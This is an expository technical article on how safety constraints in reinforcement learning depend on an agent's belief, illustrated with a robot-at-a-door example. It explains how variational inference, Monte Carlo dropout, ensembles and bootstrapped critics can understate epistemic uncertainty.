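# Miscalibrated approximate posteriors and uncertainty-based safety constraints in deep reinforcement learning

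## Safety constraints that are stated relative to a belief

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Some errors, such as crashing a helicopter, are permanent, so researchers have looked for ways to limit what an agent may try. One way is to allow an action only if, under the agent's own model of the environment, it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe or leave the agent unable to return to safety. These probabilities describe the agent's belief, which may not match the environment. In deep reinforcement learning, where the model is a neural network, the belief is also approximate and often more certain than the data justify. An agent can therefore satisfy the constraint under its belief while the actual risk is much larger than the constraint allows.

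### Markov decision processes and beliefs

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In reinforcement learning the agent does not know the transition model. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible transition models, and after each observation it assigns more probability to the models that predicted the observation well. The updated distribution is called the posterior, or belief.

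Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as the roll of a die known to be fair. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) splits the variance of an agent's return into an epistemic term and an aleatoric term. The epistemic term measures how much the expected return varies across the MDPs in the posterior, and the aleatoric term measures how much the return varies within an MDP, averaged over the posterior. With unlimited data, the epistemic term goes to zero, but the aleatoric term may remain.

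A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the events to which it gives a 5% probability happen. A chance constraint requires that an unwanted event have at most a set probability. In the form that *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses, every step has a safety cost between 0 and 1, each trajectory has a safety budget, and the designer sets the allowed probability of exceeding that budget. Whether a policy meets such a constraint depends on the true transition model, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can compute only its nominal risk, which is the probability of failure according to its belief. The actual risk is the frequency of failure in the true environment.

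### Why exploration needs a limit

Many exploration algorithms send the agent wherever it has little data. R-MAX, for example, plans as if every poorly known transition carried a bonus equal to the largest reward in the MDP. The proofs that such algorithms learn efficiently assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, so it can eventually undo every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before a reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

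Choosing the algorithm more carefully does not remove the difficulty. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing tells it in advance which is which. Trying either action could trap the agent in Hell, but never trying it could mean missing Heaven. Most theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that errors are recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent. Some do so less visibly, by judging the agent only against what was still achievable from the states it reached. An agent in Hell does perfectly well by that standard, since all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead give the agent a mentor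 it can ask for help in unfamiliar states.

A Bayesian agent needs another source of advance warning, which it gets from a prior that links states to one another. For example, an agent that has seen the height of a cliff from above can, without jumping, infer something about climbing back up. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which uncertainty about different transitions is correlated, and note that safe exploration usually requires such correlations.

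Their constraint requires a minimum probability of return rather than certainty. In most environments there is a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events breaks the system, so a policy that had to be certain of returning would hardly move.

### The return guarantee

Call the agent's starting point the home state, $s_0$. The agent follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a recall time $T$, when someone ends the experiment (the fuel is running low, say). It then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

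$$\text{for some } \pi_r:\quad E_\beta\Big[\,E_{S_T \sim (P,\,\pi_o)}\big[\Pr(\text{home} \mid S_T,\, P,\, \pi_r)\big]\Big] \ge \delta .$$

The formula nests three expectations. The innermost is the probability of getting home from the recall state $S_T$ under one transition model $P$, written as the expectation of a variable that equals 1 if the agent ever reaches home and 0 if it does not. The middle expectation averages over the agent's possible states at recall, which depend on $T$ and on chance events on the way out. For convenience, Moldovan and Abbeel let the recall arrive with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, which means after about 100 steps on average at their grid-world setting of $\gamma = 0.99$. The inner two expectations concern aleatoric uncertainty. The outermost, $E_\beta$, averages over transition models drawn from the belief and is the only one that concerns epistemic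 uncertainty.

Suppose a robot stands in front of a door that will close behind it. Under the robot's belief, the door will reopen from the far side with probability 0.95 and lock for good with probability 0.05. There is no other way back and no other danger. The return policy is to turn round and push. If the door reopens, the robot gets home with probability 1, and if it locks, with probability 0. The average under the belief is 0.95, so with δ = 0.9 the constraint allows the robot to enter.

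In the true environment, however, as in every environment the robot considers possible, its chance of return is either 1 or 0. If the door instead had a worn latch that the robot knew jammed permanently on a random 5% of uses, the chance of return would be 0.95 in any building with that latch. The constraint treats the two doors identically because $E_\beta$ averages the chance of return over the robot's belief, which gives 0.95 in both cases. A robot trapped behind the locked door had faced an actual risk of 100%, although its nominal risk was 5%.

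A constraint stated relative to a belief can also rule out a move that is in fact safe. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, an agent can always step down from a square but can climb at most one level, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. At first the agent rejects a safe move because it knows of no way back. It accepts the same move after seeing more of the map.

### Three definitions that fail

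The order of the quantifiers in the formula matters because it requires a single return policy to work on average across the whole belief. Requiring only that each possible environment have some return policy of its own would not be enough, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a counterexample. In it, two MDPs are equally likely, and the way back runs through a different state in each. A return policy exists in both MDPs, but an agent that does not know which MDP it is in has only an even chance of choosing the right one.

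Marking certain states or actions as forbidden is also not enough, because safety is a property of the policy and depends on how often the agent takes a risk as well as where. In another of their examples, a policy that passes repeatedly through a state B is safe at level 0.8, while a policy that reaches B and then keeps repeating a different action ends in a trap with probability 1. B therefore cannot be classified as safe or unsafe independently of the policy.

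Replacing a learned model's belief with its mean can make an unsafe action appear to satisfy the constraint, even though the constraint is itself an average. The mean is a single transition model whose probabilities are averages over the belief. In the doorway example, the door in the mean model opens with probability 0.95 *on each push*. A robot that pushes twice gets out with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and one that keeps pushing gets out almost surely. With δ = 0.99, the mean model would therefore let the robot in. The correct calculation keeps it out, because the real lock is the same at every push and the probability of getting out stays at 0.95. The mean model treats epistemic uncertainty about the lock as aleatoric uncertainty, and so wrongly lets it average out over repeated attempts.

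Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample has the same structure, with two equally likely MDPs and a policy that repeats one action. They also tested the shortcut on a simulated Mars rover, where a constraint of 0.98 on the mean model performed as poorly as no safety constraint.

### Computing a bound on the chance of return

Checking the correct constraint is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by encoding 3SAT, a standard hard problem, as the problem of finding the way home in an MDP. 3SAT is the problem of deciding, given a list of clauses with three true-or-false conditions each, whether some assignment of truth values satisfies at least one condition in every clause. The MDP has a state for each condition, which the agent can leave only if the condition is true, and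 the belief is uniform over all assignments. A route home must pass through one true condition per clause, so the probability of return is above zero exactly when the clauses have a solution. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is therefore at least as hard as solving 3SAT.

Their way round this is to compute a lower bound on the probability of return and to constrain the bound. The bound does use the mean transition model, but it charges a penalty at each step for the uncertainty that the mean hides:

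$$\sigma^{\beta}_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\!\left[\min\!\left(0,\; P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right].$$

For each next state $s'$, one takes the transition models in the belief that make $s'$ less likely than the mean does, and averages the shortfall as a negative number. The sum of these averages over all next states, σ, is zero when the belief has settled on one model and negative otherwise. The exact correction is the covariance, within the same sampled environment, between the probability of a transition and the value of the state it leads to, but it depends on the policy and is awkward to compute. Since the values here are probabilities between 0 and 1, σ is a lower bound on that covariance. If one adds σ to the reward at every step, the value of the mean MDP never exceeds the true average over the belief.

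The problem then splits into two tractable problems, both of which can be solved by linear programming. The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP for the best return policy, which yields a pessimistic chance of return $v_s$ from every state. It then looks for the most informative outbound policy that keeps the penalised average of $v_s$ at or above δ.

For the doorway the numbers come out neatly. Pushing the door has mean success probability 0.95, and the penalty is $-2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = -0.095$. A failed push leaves the robot where it was, so

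$$v = -0.095 + 0.95 \times 1 + 0.05\,v, \qquad \text{which gives } v = 0.90 .$$

The true average is 0.95, so the bound overestimates the probability of failure as 10% instead of 5%. The algorithm barely admits the robot at δ = 0.9 and keeps it out at δ = 0.93, although the exact constraint would admit it at both values. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in a grid world where a move was safe with probability 0.8, but their explorer made it only when δ was 0.6 or less.

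This margin is useful, but the algorithm computes it from the belief. If the robot had assigned a probability of 0.999 to the door reopening, the penalty would have shrunk to about −0.002 and the bound would have risen to 0.998. An overconfident belief both raises the estimated chance of return and removes most of the safety margin.

The Mars simulation gives some idea of how much the constraint limits exploration in practice. The rover explored an area of 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps, with a prior based on satellite height data. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel used the drop in entropy (a measure of total uncertainty) of the rover's height map to measure how much it learned.

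| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No constraint | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it promptly got stuck in a crater, so the constraint helped exploration. These figures do not test calibration, because they measure only how much the rover learned. The true frequency of return could have been far from 0.98 without affecting them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also found that requiring a way back helped exploration, on a smaller patch of Martian terrain. A rover that checked each step for hazards but not for a way back quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target, whereas the full method explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

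The level δ applies to each round of planning, not to the whole run, because the algorithm replans after every step and, as printed, takes the current state as the new home each time. If every round used its whole allowance and failures were independent, the chance of remaining able to return throughout fifty rounds at δ = 0.98 would be 36%. This calculation is pessimistic, since most steps involve no risk at all, but the per-round constraint does not rule out that outcome.

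### Expected risk and confidence about risk

The return guarantee limits an average. A designer might want something different, namely confidence that the true risk is low. Write $f(M)$ for a policy's probability of failure in environment $M$. A limit on expected risk under the belief is

$$E_\beta[f(M)] \le \varepsilon ,$$

and a demand for confidence is

$$\beta\big(f(M) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

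With ε = 2% and α = 5%, the choice is between requiring an expected risk of at most 2% and requiring 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 2%. The following beliefs, made up for illustration, show how one requirement can be met without the other.

| Belief about the true risk | Expected risk | Probability that the true risk is at most 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for certain | 1% | 100% |
| 0% (weight 0.8) or 5% (weight 0.2) | 1% | 80% |
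| 0% (weight 0.99) or 100% (weight 0.01) | 1% | 99% |
| 0% (weight 0.96) or 100% (weight 0.04) | 4% | 96% |

The top three beliefs share an expected risk of 1% and pass the limit on the average, but the one that allows for a true risk of 5% fails the confidence requirement. The belief in the bottom row meets the confidence requirement but fails the limit on the average, because it leaves a 4% chance of certain disaster. The confidence requirement is therefore not always the stricter one. The two requirements still constrain each other loosely. By Markov's inequality, an expected risk of 1% implies at least 90% confidence that the true risk is below 10%.

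Researchers have long applied confidence requirements to rewards. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which looks for the policy with the highest return that can be guaranteed with probability $1-\epsilon$ over the posterior. Finding this policy is also NP-hard for general uncertainty in the parameters. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) mentions 0.05 as a typical value of $\epsilon$, the allowed probability of falling short of the guaranteed return. For safety, *Risk-aware Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Cautious Exploration* approximates moments of the agent's belief about its own risk, so that the agent can account for both the mean and the spread of that belief.

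*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains why one might distrust a prediction of harm that is averaged over different theories of the world. If several theories fit the data equally well and an unknown one of them is right, the average may understate the harm that the correct theory predicts. Taking the highest prediction from any of the theories would be safe, but a single plausible theory that predicts harm from every action would then block them all. The paper proposes taking the highest prediction among theories that retain enough posterior weight. Whether this carries over to neural networks depends on what the proofs assume.

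An approximation that narrows the belief also affects the two constraints differently. Suppose it collapses the second row of the table into the first. The expected risk stays at 1%, while the confidence rises from 80% to 100%. For a single risky step, the expected risk can therefore be unaffected by a loss of epistemic uncertainty that makes the confidence unreliable. It loses this advantage when the same unknown fact matters more than once, as the repeated pushes on the door show.

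### What an exact posterior promises

Nominal risk matches the actual frequency of failure if the agent computes its posterior exactly and the prior is well specified, meaning that environments occur with the frequencies the prior assigns them. When the agent collects data in many environments drawn from such a prior, some cases will leave it with the same data and hence the same belief. Among those cases, the true environments are distributed according to that belief, so if the nominal risk is 5%, the agent fails in 5% of them. This holds for any policy, including one the agent picked after searching through thousands of candidates, because the belief is already conditioned on everything that went into the choice.

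*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) uses a consequence of this to test software. Averaging exact posteriors over data simulated in this way recovers the prior, so any discrepancy indicates an error in the analysis. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) treats the property as well known. However, *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for any single parameter value. The agent acts in a single environment, which is one parameter value in this sense.

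In the doorway example, the constraint means that if 1,000 robots enter 1,000 buildings drawn from the prior, about 950 return. A manufacturer with a thousand customers may find that acceptable. If all 1,000 robots enter the same building, the risk is not spread, because either all of them return or none do. The robots' beliefs are equally well calibrated in both cases.

The promise also fails if the prior is wrong. If doors lock in 20% of buildings, the manufacturer loses about 200 robots instead of the 50 it expected under the constraint, even with exact computation. The figure of 0.8 in the grid world likewise depends on the assumption that heights are independent and uniform between 1 and 5. If the terrain had more cliffs, the same move would be more dangerous, but its nominal risk would be unchanged.

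Bengio and colleagues ran an experiment in which both conditions hold. Their agent chose among 10 actions whose average rewards depended on an unknown string of ten bits. The experimenters drew the string uniformly at random, and the agent began with the matching uniform prior over all 1,024 possibilities. A reward above a threshold counted as an explosion and ended the episode. One safety filter rejected any action whose probability of harm, averaged over the posterior, exceeded a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent never died when the limit was small and died often when it was larger. Much of this increase had nothing to do with belief. Even a filter that used the true bit string allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying during the episode. Correct probabilities therefore protect the agent only if the designer sets the limit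 on the right event, such as death at any point in the episode.

A related distinction arises in testing inference software. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that the usual test covers the whole range of data sets that the prior makes plausible, whereas someone who has already observed data wants to know whether the computation works for those data. Exact inference passes both tests. A method that is calibrated on average over the prior can still be overconfident for the data that a particular robot has collected. The posteriors that deep reinforcement learning obtains from dropout, variational inference or ensembles are not guaranteed to be calibrated even on average.

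## How variational inference, dropout and ensembles lose uncertainty

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each set and averages the outputs. The spread of the outputs measures the epistemic uncertainty. No formula gives the exact posterior over the weights, so agents approximate it with variational inference, dropout or an ensemble. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that such an approximation can fail because the family of distributions that the method searches contains nothing close to the posterior, or because the search misses a good approximation within the family.

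### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the calculation of a posterior into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions $q$ over the weights $\theta$, and training looks for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the exact posterior $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\big[\ln q(\theta) - \ln p(\theta \mid \text{data})\big].$$

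Nobody can evaluate this expression directly, because it contains the unknown posterior. Minimising it is equivalent, however, to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which contains only known quantities:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \sum_n E_q\big[\ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\text{prior}\big).$$

The sum is larger when $q$ puts more probability on weights that predict the data well, and the last term penalises differences between $q$ and the prior.

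The divergence is an average over $q$, so a possibility to which $q$ gives no probability adds nothing to it, even if that possibility has appreciable posterior probability. In the example of the robot at the door, the posterior chance of being locked in is 5%. If $q$ puts all its probability on the door that reopens, the reported chance drops to zero, yet the divergence is only $\ln(1/0.95) = 0.051$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.) In general, dropping a hypothesis of probability $m$ adds $-\ln(1-m)$ to the divergence, which is close to $m$ when $m$ is small. The objective is therefore least sensitive to improbable hypotheses, which safety constraints often depend on.

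If the family includes the exact posterior, the minimum is still at 5%, where the divergence is zero. The approximation loses uncertainty when the family cannot represent two separate possibilities. Suppose the lock depends on a single weight whose posterior has two humps, both Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The larger is centred on 0 and means that the door reopens, and the smaller is centred on 10 and means that it locks. A single Gaussian that covers only the larger hump has a divergence of 0.051 nats. One wide enough to match the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of about 1.5 nats, because it places probability in the gap where the posterior has almost none. Minimising the divergence therefore favours the narrow fit. The divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, would be infinite for any $q$ that gave zero probability to the locked door,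 but it is an average over the posterior, which nobody can compute.

Most variational BNNs also assume that the weights are independent Gaussians, which is called the mean-field or factorised approximation. If two weights each have variance 1 under the exact posterior and a correlation of 0.9, the best factorised fit gives each weight a variance of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, which is the variance of one weight when the other is held fixed.

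| Direction in weight space | Exact variance | Fitted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight alone | 1 | 0.19 |
| Along (1, 1), both weights rising together | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| Along (1, −1), one rising as the other falls | 0.1 | 0.19 |

The fitted distribution understates tenfold the variance of a prediction that depends on the sum of the weights, and overstates almost twofold the variance of one that depends on their difference. It is therefore overconfident about some predictions and underconfident about others. Averaging its calibration over many predictions could hide both errors.

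### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues proved that, for some networks, errors in the distribution over weights do not cancel in the output, so they affect the predictions an agent acts on. Their theorems cover fully connected networks with one hidden layer and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

For a factorised Gaussian over all the weights, take two inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ and a third input $\mathbf{r}$ on the straight line between them. If the line passes through the origin and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to the origin than both endpoints are, then

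$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{r})] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{p})] + \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{q})].$$

The same bound holds if the line crosses one of the planes $x_d = 0$ at a right angle and $\mathbf{r}$ is closer to that plane than both endpoints are. The restriction is stronger for dropout if the network does not drop its inputs. The variance is then a convex function of the input, so between any two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. If an agent has enough data to reduce the variance to 0.01 at each of two points, the variance halfway between them can be at most 0.02 with the factorised Gaussian and 0.01 with dropout, however far apart the points are. The condition about the origin is less restrictive than it looks, because practitioners usually centre their data, which tends to put the origin in the middle.

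The reason is visible in the formula for the output variance. With the first layer fixed, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{x})] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(\mathbf{x}))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $w_i$ are the output weights, $b$ is the output bias and $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, which is a linear function of $\mathbf{x}$ plus a constant. Every term is convex in $\mathbf{x}$, so the sum cannot be low at two points and high between them. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that made such a shape possible, but the approximation assumes those correlations away. As the proof uses only the form of the approximation, a better optimiser or a different prior cannot remove the restriction.

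The exact posterior might also have no extra uncertainty between clusters, as in Bayesian linear regression, where the exact variance is convex. To test this, Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a plane and compared them with two references. The first was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers use as a gold standard. The second was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows exact inference and to which a BNN converges as its layers become infinitely wide. The references agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

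The theorem does not cover deeper networks, but they had the same problem in these experiments. With two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely, but training did not find these solutions. Along the line joining the clusters, the standard deviation was often about ten times too small in the gap and somewhat too large at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started one search from weights that already gave the right shape of uncertainty, maximising the ELBO removed it, so the objective is at least part of the cause. Farquhar, Smith and Gal had argued in 2020 that the factorised approximation becomes less restrictive with depth, but they judged it by classification benchmarks and by distances between distributions over weights, which do not establish how uncertain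 the predictions are in a particular gap.

Such errors can make an agent collect the wrong data. Foong and colleagues gave each method five measurements from a dataset on naval propulsion plants, then added fifty more, each time taking the point where the method's predictive variance was highest. They then measured the error on held-out data, scaled so that a model that always predicts the average has an error near 1.

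| Method (one hidden layer) | Error, points chosen by uncertainty | Error, points chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The variational network selected no points from many clusters, including all those closest to the origin, and too many from the outer ones. With four hidden layers, its error was 0.31, against 0.32 for random selection, so its uncertainty was no longer harmful but was still close to useless for selecting points. An agent that explores under a safety constraint faces a related problem because it also relies on the variance to identify unfamiliar regions.

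*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a less restrictive approximation, the linearised Laplace, performed far better in the gaps between clusters of data. This older technique fits a Gaussian around the trained weights and treats the network as linear in them nearby. It does not scale as well to large networks. The paper also found that the standard train-and-test splits of common regression benchmarks do not test uncertainty between clusters, so a method can do well on them and still have the defect.

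### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. On each training pass, it sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally keep all units active after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to keep dropping units at prediction time. The same input goes through the network $T$ times, each time with a new random mask, and the average output is the prediction. The predictive variance is the variance across the passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty, plus a constant $\tau^{-1}$, which represents observation noise and is aleatoric. Any network trained with dropout can supply this estimate without retraining.

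Gal and Ghahramani's justification is that dropout already performs variational inference. Each weight matrix equals a learned matrix $M$ with a random selection of columns set to zero, and the distribution of this random matrix serves as $q$. With ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the training loss then matches a variational objective for a deep Gaussian process. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict values far beyond the data. A standard network predicted a senseless value with confidence. The dropout network's prediction was also senseless, but it had a wide spread.

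Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a flaw in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation. Under dropout, a column of weights is either zero or exactly its learned value. A smooth posterior gives these two values zero probability, which leaves the KL divergence between the two distributions undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had worked around this by adding a little noise or by rounding the weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues showed that both workarounds lead in the limit to a different objective, which they named the quasi-KL divergence. When they used it to approximate a full Gaussian with one confined to fewer dimensions, the best fit was the solution of principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance and sets the variance in every other direction to zero.

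A more practical objection concerns how the spread responds to data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that, with the dropout rate and the regulariser fixed, duplicating every observation leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. An agent that has seen the same evidence once is as uncertain as one that has seen it a thousand times. An appendix to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* works this out for a linear network with $d$ units that estimates the mean of a random quantity. If the network keeps each unit with probability $p$, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its predictions satisfy

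$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{d\,p}} .$$

With 20 units and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is always 22% of the mean. An estimate of 10 has a spread of 2.2 whether it is based on ten observations or ten million, so dropout is underconfident when data are plentiful. An estimate close to zero has a spread close to zero even if it is based on a single observation. This matters for safety because an agent that estimated the harm from an accident this way would be most certain of its lowest estimates. Deep networks don't necessarily follow this formula, but in the same paper's regression test, a network with two hidden layers of 20 units also kept a wide spread as data accumulated.

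This underconfidence can stop an agent from settling on the best action. Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling to choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. On each turn, it draws one hypothesis from its belief and acts as though it were true. With a reasonable posterior, it soon picks the better machine almost every time, and its total loss grows only logarithmically with time. With dropout, every draw has a fixed chance of masking the units that favour the better machine, so the loss grows linearly. Foong and colleagues saw related behaviour in the propulsion data, where dropout's uncertainty did not fall for clusters that had already been sampled heavily.

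One reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Concrete Dropout* does this by gradient descent and reports better-calibrated uncertainty in large models. Tuning could work in the linear example, since the spread vanishes as $p$ approaches 1. Osband and colleagues accept that tuning improves the approximation in the long run, but object that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it comes to exact inference. The convexity result also still applies, because it holds for every dropout rate.

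### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately, and the disagreement between them serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each of $M$ networks outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for its prediction. If $\mu_*$ is the average of the means, the variance of the ensemble is

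$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2 .$$

The average of the networks' individual variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures how much they disagree. The recommended default is five networks with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random resample, a common statistical method for creating variety, but performance fell. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

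Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble measures how much the outcome of training depends on chance. Nothing in the training procedure ensures that networks are sampled in proportion to their posterior probability. If the shared data are unrepresentative, or the shared architecture leads to the wrong extrapolation, all the networks can make the same error, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty will be low where they do.

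Osband and colleagues give the example of an agent that has never received a reward. Every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited, so their disagreement there is also zero. The same could happen to an ensemble of safety critics, which are learned functions that predict the chance or cost of a future violation from a state and an action. If the agent has behaved safely so far, its data contain no violations, and every critic can fit the data by predicting no danger anywhere.

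Their remedy is to give each member a fixed random function, called a prior function, and to train a network so that the sum of the two fits the data. The trained network compensates for the prior function where there are data, so the members agree there, but they can disagree elsewhere because their prior functions differ. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure yields exact samples from the posterior if random noise is also added to the data. The samples are no longer exact for deep networks, and the amount of disagreement depends on how large the designer makes the prior functions. In a pole swing-up task, agents with small prior functions settled too early on doing nothing, while those with large ones took longer to learn. Prior functions that are too large make the ensemble underconfident until enough data arrive.

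Even an ensemble drawn from the exact posterior has too few members to represent rare hypotheses. In the doorway example, each member would have a 5% chance of representing the door that locks. All five members miss it with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$, and the agent estimates the risk as zero. If exactly one member includes it, the agent estimates the risk as 20%, which is four times too high. The estimate is right on average over many ensembles, but an agent has only one, and five members cannot produce an estimate of 5%.

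| Posterior probability of the hypothesis | Chance that five samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 2,995 |

Estimates of spread are less affected but are still noisy. If five predictions come from a Gaussian, their sample standard deviation is less than 42% of the true value one time in twenty, and more than 154% of it just as often.

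Even so, ensembles often predict better than methods that are more formally Bayesian. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, ensembles matched or outperformed dropout, and later comparisons under distribution shift have mostly favoured ensembles too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that ensembles can do better because Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do well when none of them is true. If so, good predictions are evidence that an ensemble is useful, but not that disagreement among its members approximates a posterior. A designer who needs the probability of a rare event cannot infer from good average performance that the ensemble will estimate it well.

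### Critics trained on their own predictions

Many agents do not model the environment at all. They learn a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from a state and an action, or the future cost if it is a safety critic. As nobody supplies the correct totals, the agent builds its own training target from the reward $r$ that it observed and its current prediction for the next state $s'$:

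$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a').$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take next, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Using a later prediction in the target for an earlier one is called bootstrapping. Uncertainty about distant consequences can reach earlier predictions only through these targets, and it can be lost in the process.

Osband and colleagues show how uncertainty disappears when an agent trains a variational critic in the usual way. Suppose state $s_1$ always leads to $s_2$ without reward, so that (ignoring discounting) their values are equal. The agent has a correct belief about the value of $s_2$, with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. It trains its belief about the value of $s_1$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, by minimising the expected squared difference between independent draws from the two beliefs. That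 expectation is $(\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$, which is smallest when $\mu = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma = 0$. The agent becomes certain about the value of $s_1$ while remaining uncertain about the equal value of $s_2$. The error would occur even with exact inference at each step, because the training objective treats the draws as independent even though they describe the same future.

Ensembles can avoid this if each member learns from its own predictions. A popular alternative is to compute a single cautious target and train all the members on it. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares the two approaches in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its predictions. The agent aims to estimate each value pessimistically, for example as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. With independent targets, member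 $i$ trains on $r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')$, and the agent subtracts the standard deviation only when it uses the finished ensemble. With shared targets, the agent also subtracts it inside every target, so all members train on the same number.

Sharing looks more cautious, but it can produce estimates that are too high. Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks, for which the training process has an exact solution. Let $e_i$ be the part of member $i$'s random initial predictions that remains after a single round of fitting to the data. Let $B$ be the matrix that carries values backwards along the trajectories in the dataset. The amounts subtracted for pessimism are then

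$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{E\big[(B e_i)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{E\big[e_i^2\big]} ,$$

with squares and roots taken entry by entry. Independent targets carry each member's errors backwards and then measure their spread, which cannot be negative. Shared targets measure the spread at each step and then carry it backwards. As $B$ can have negative entries, the result can be negative, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimated value.

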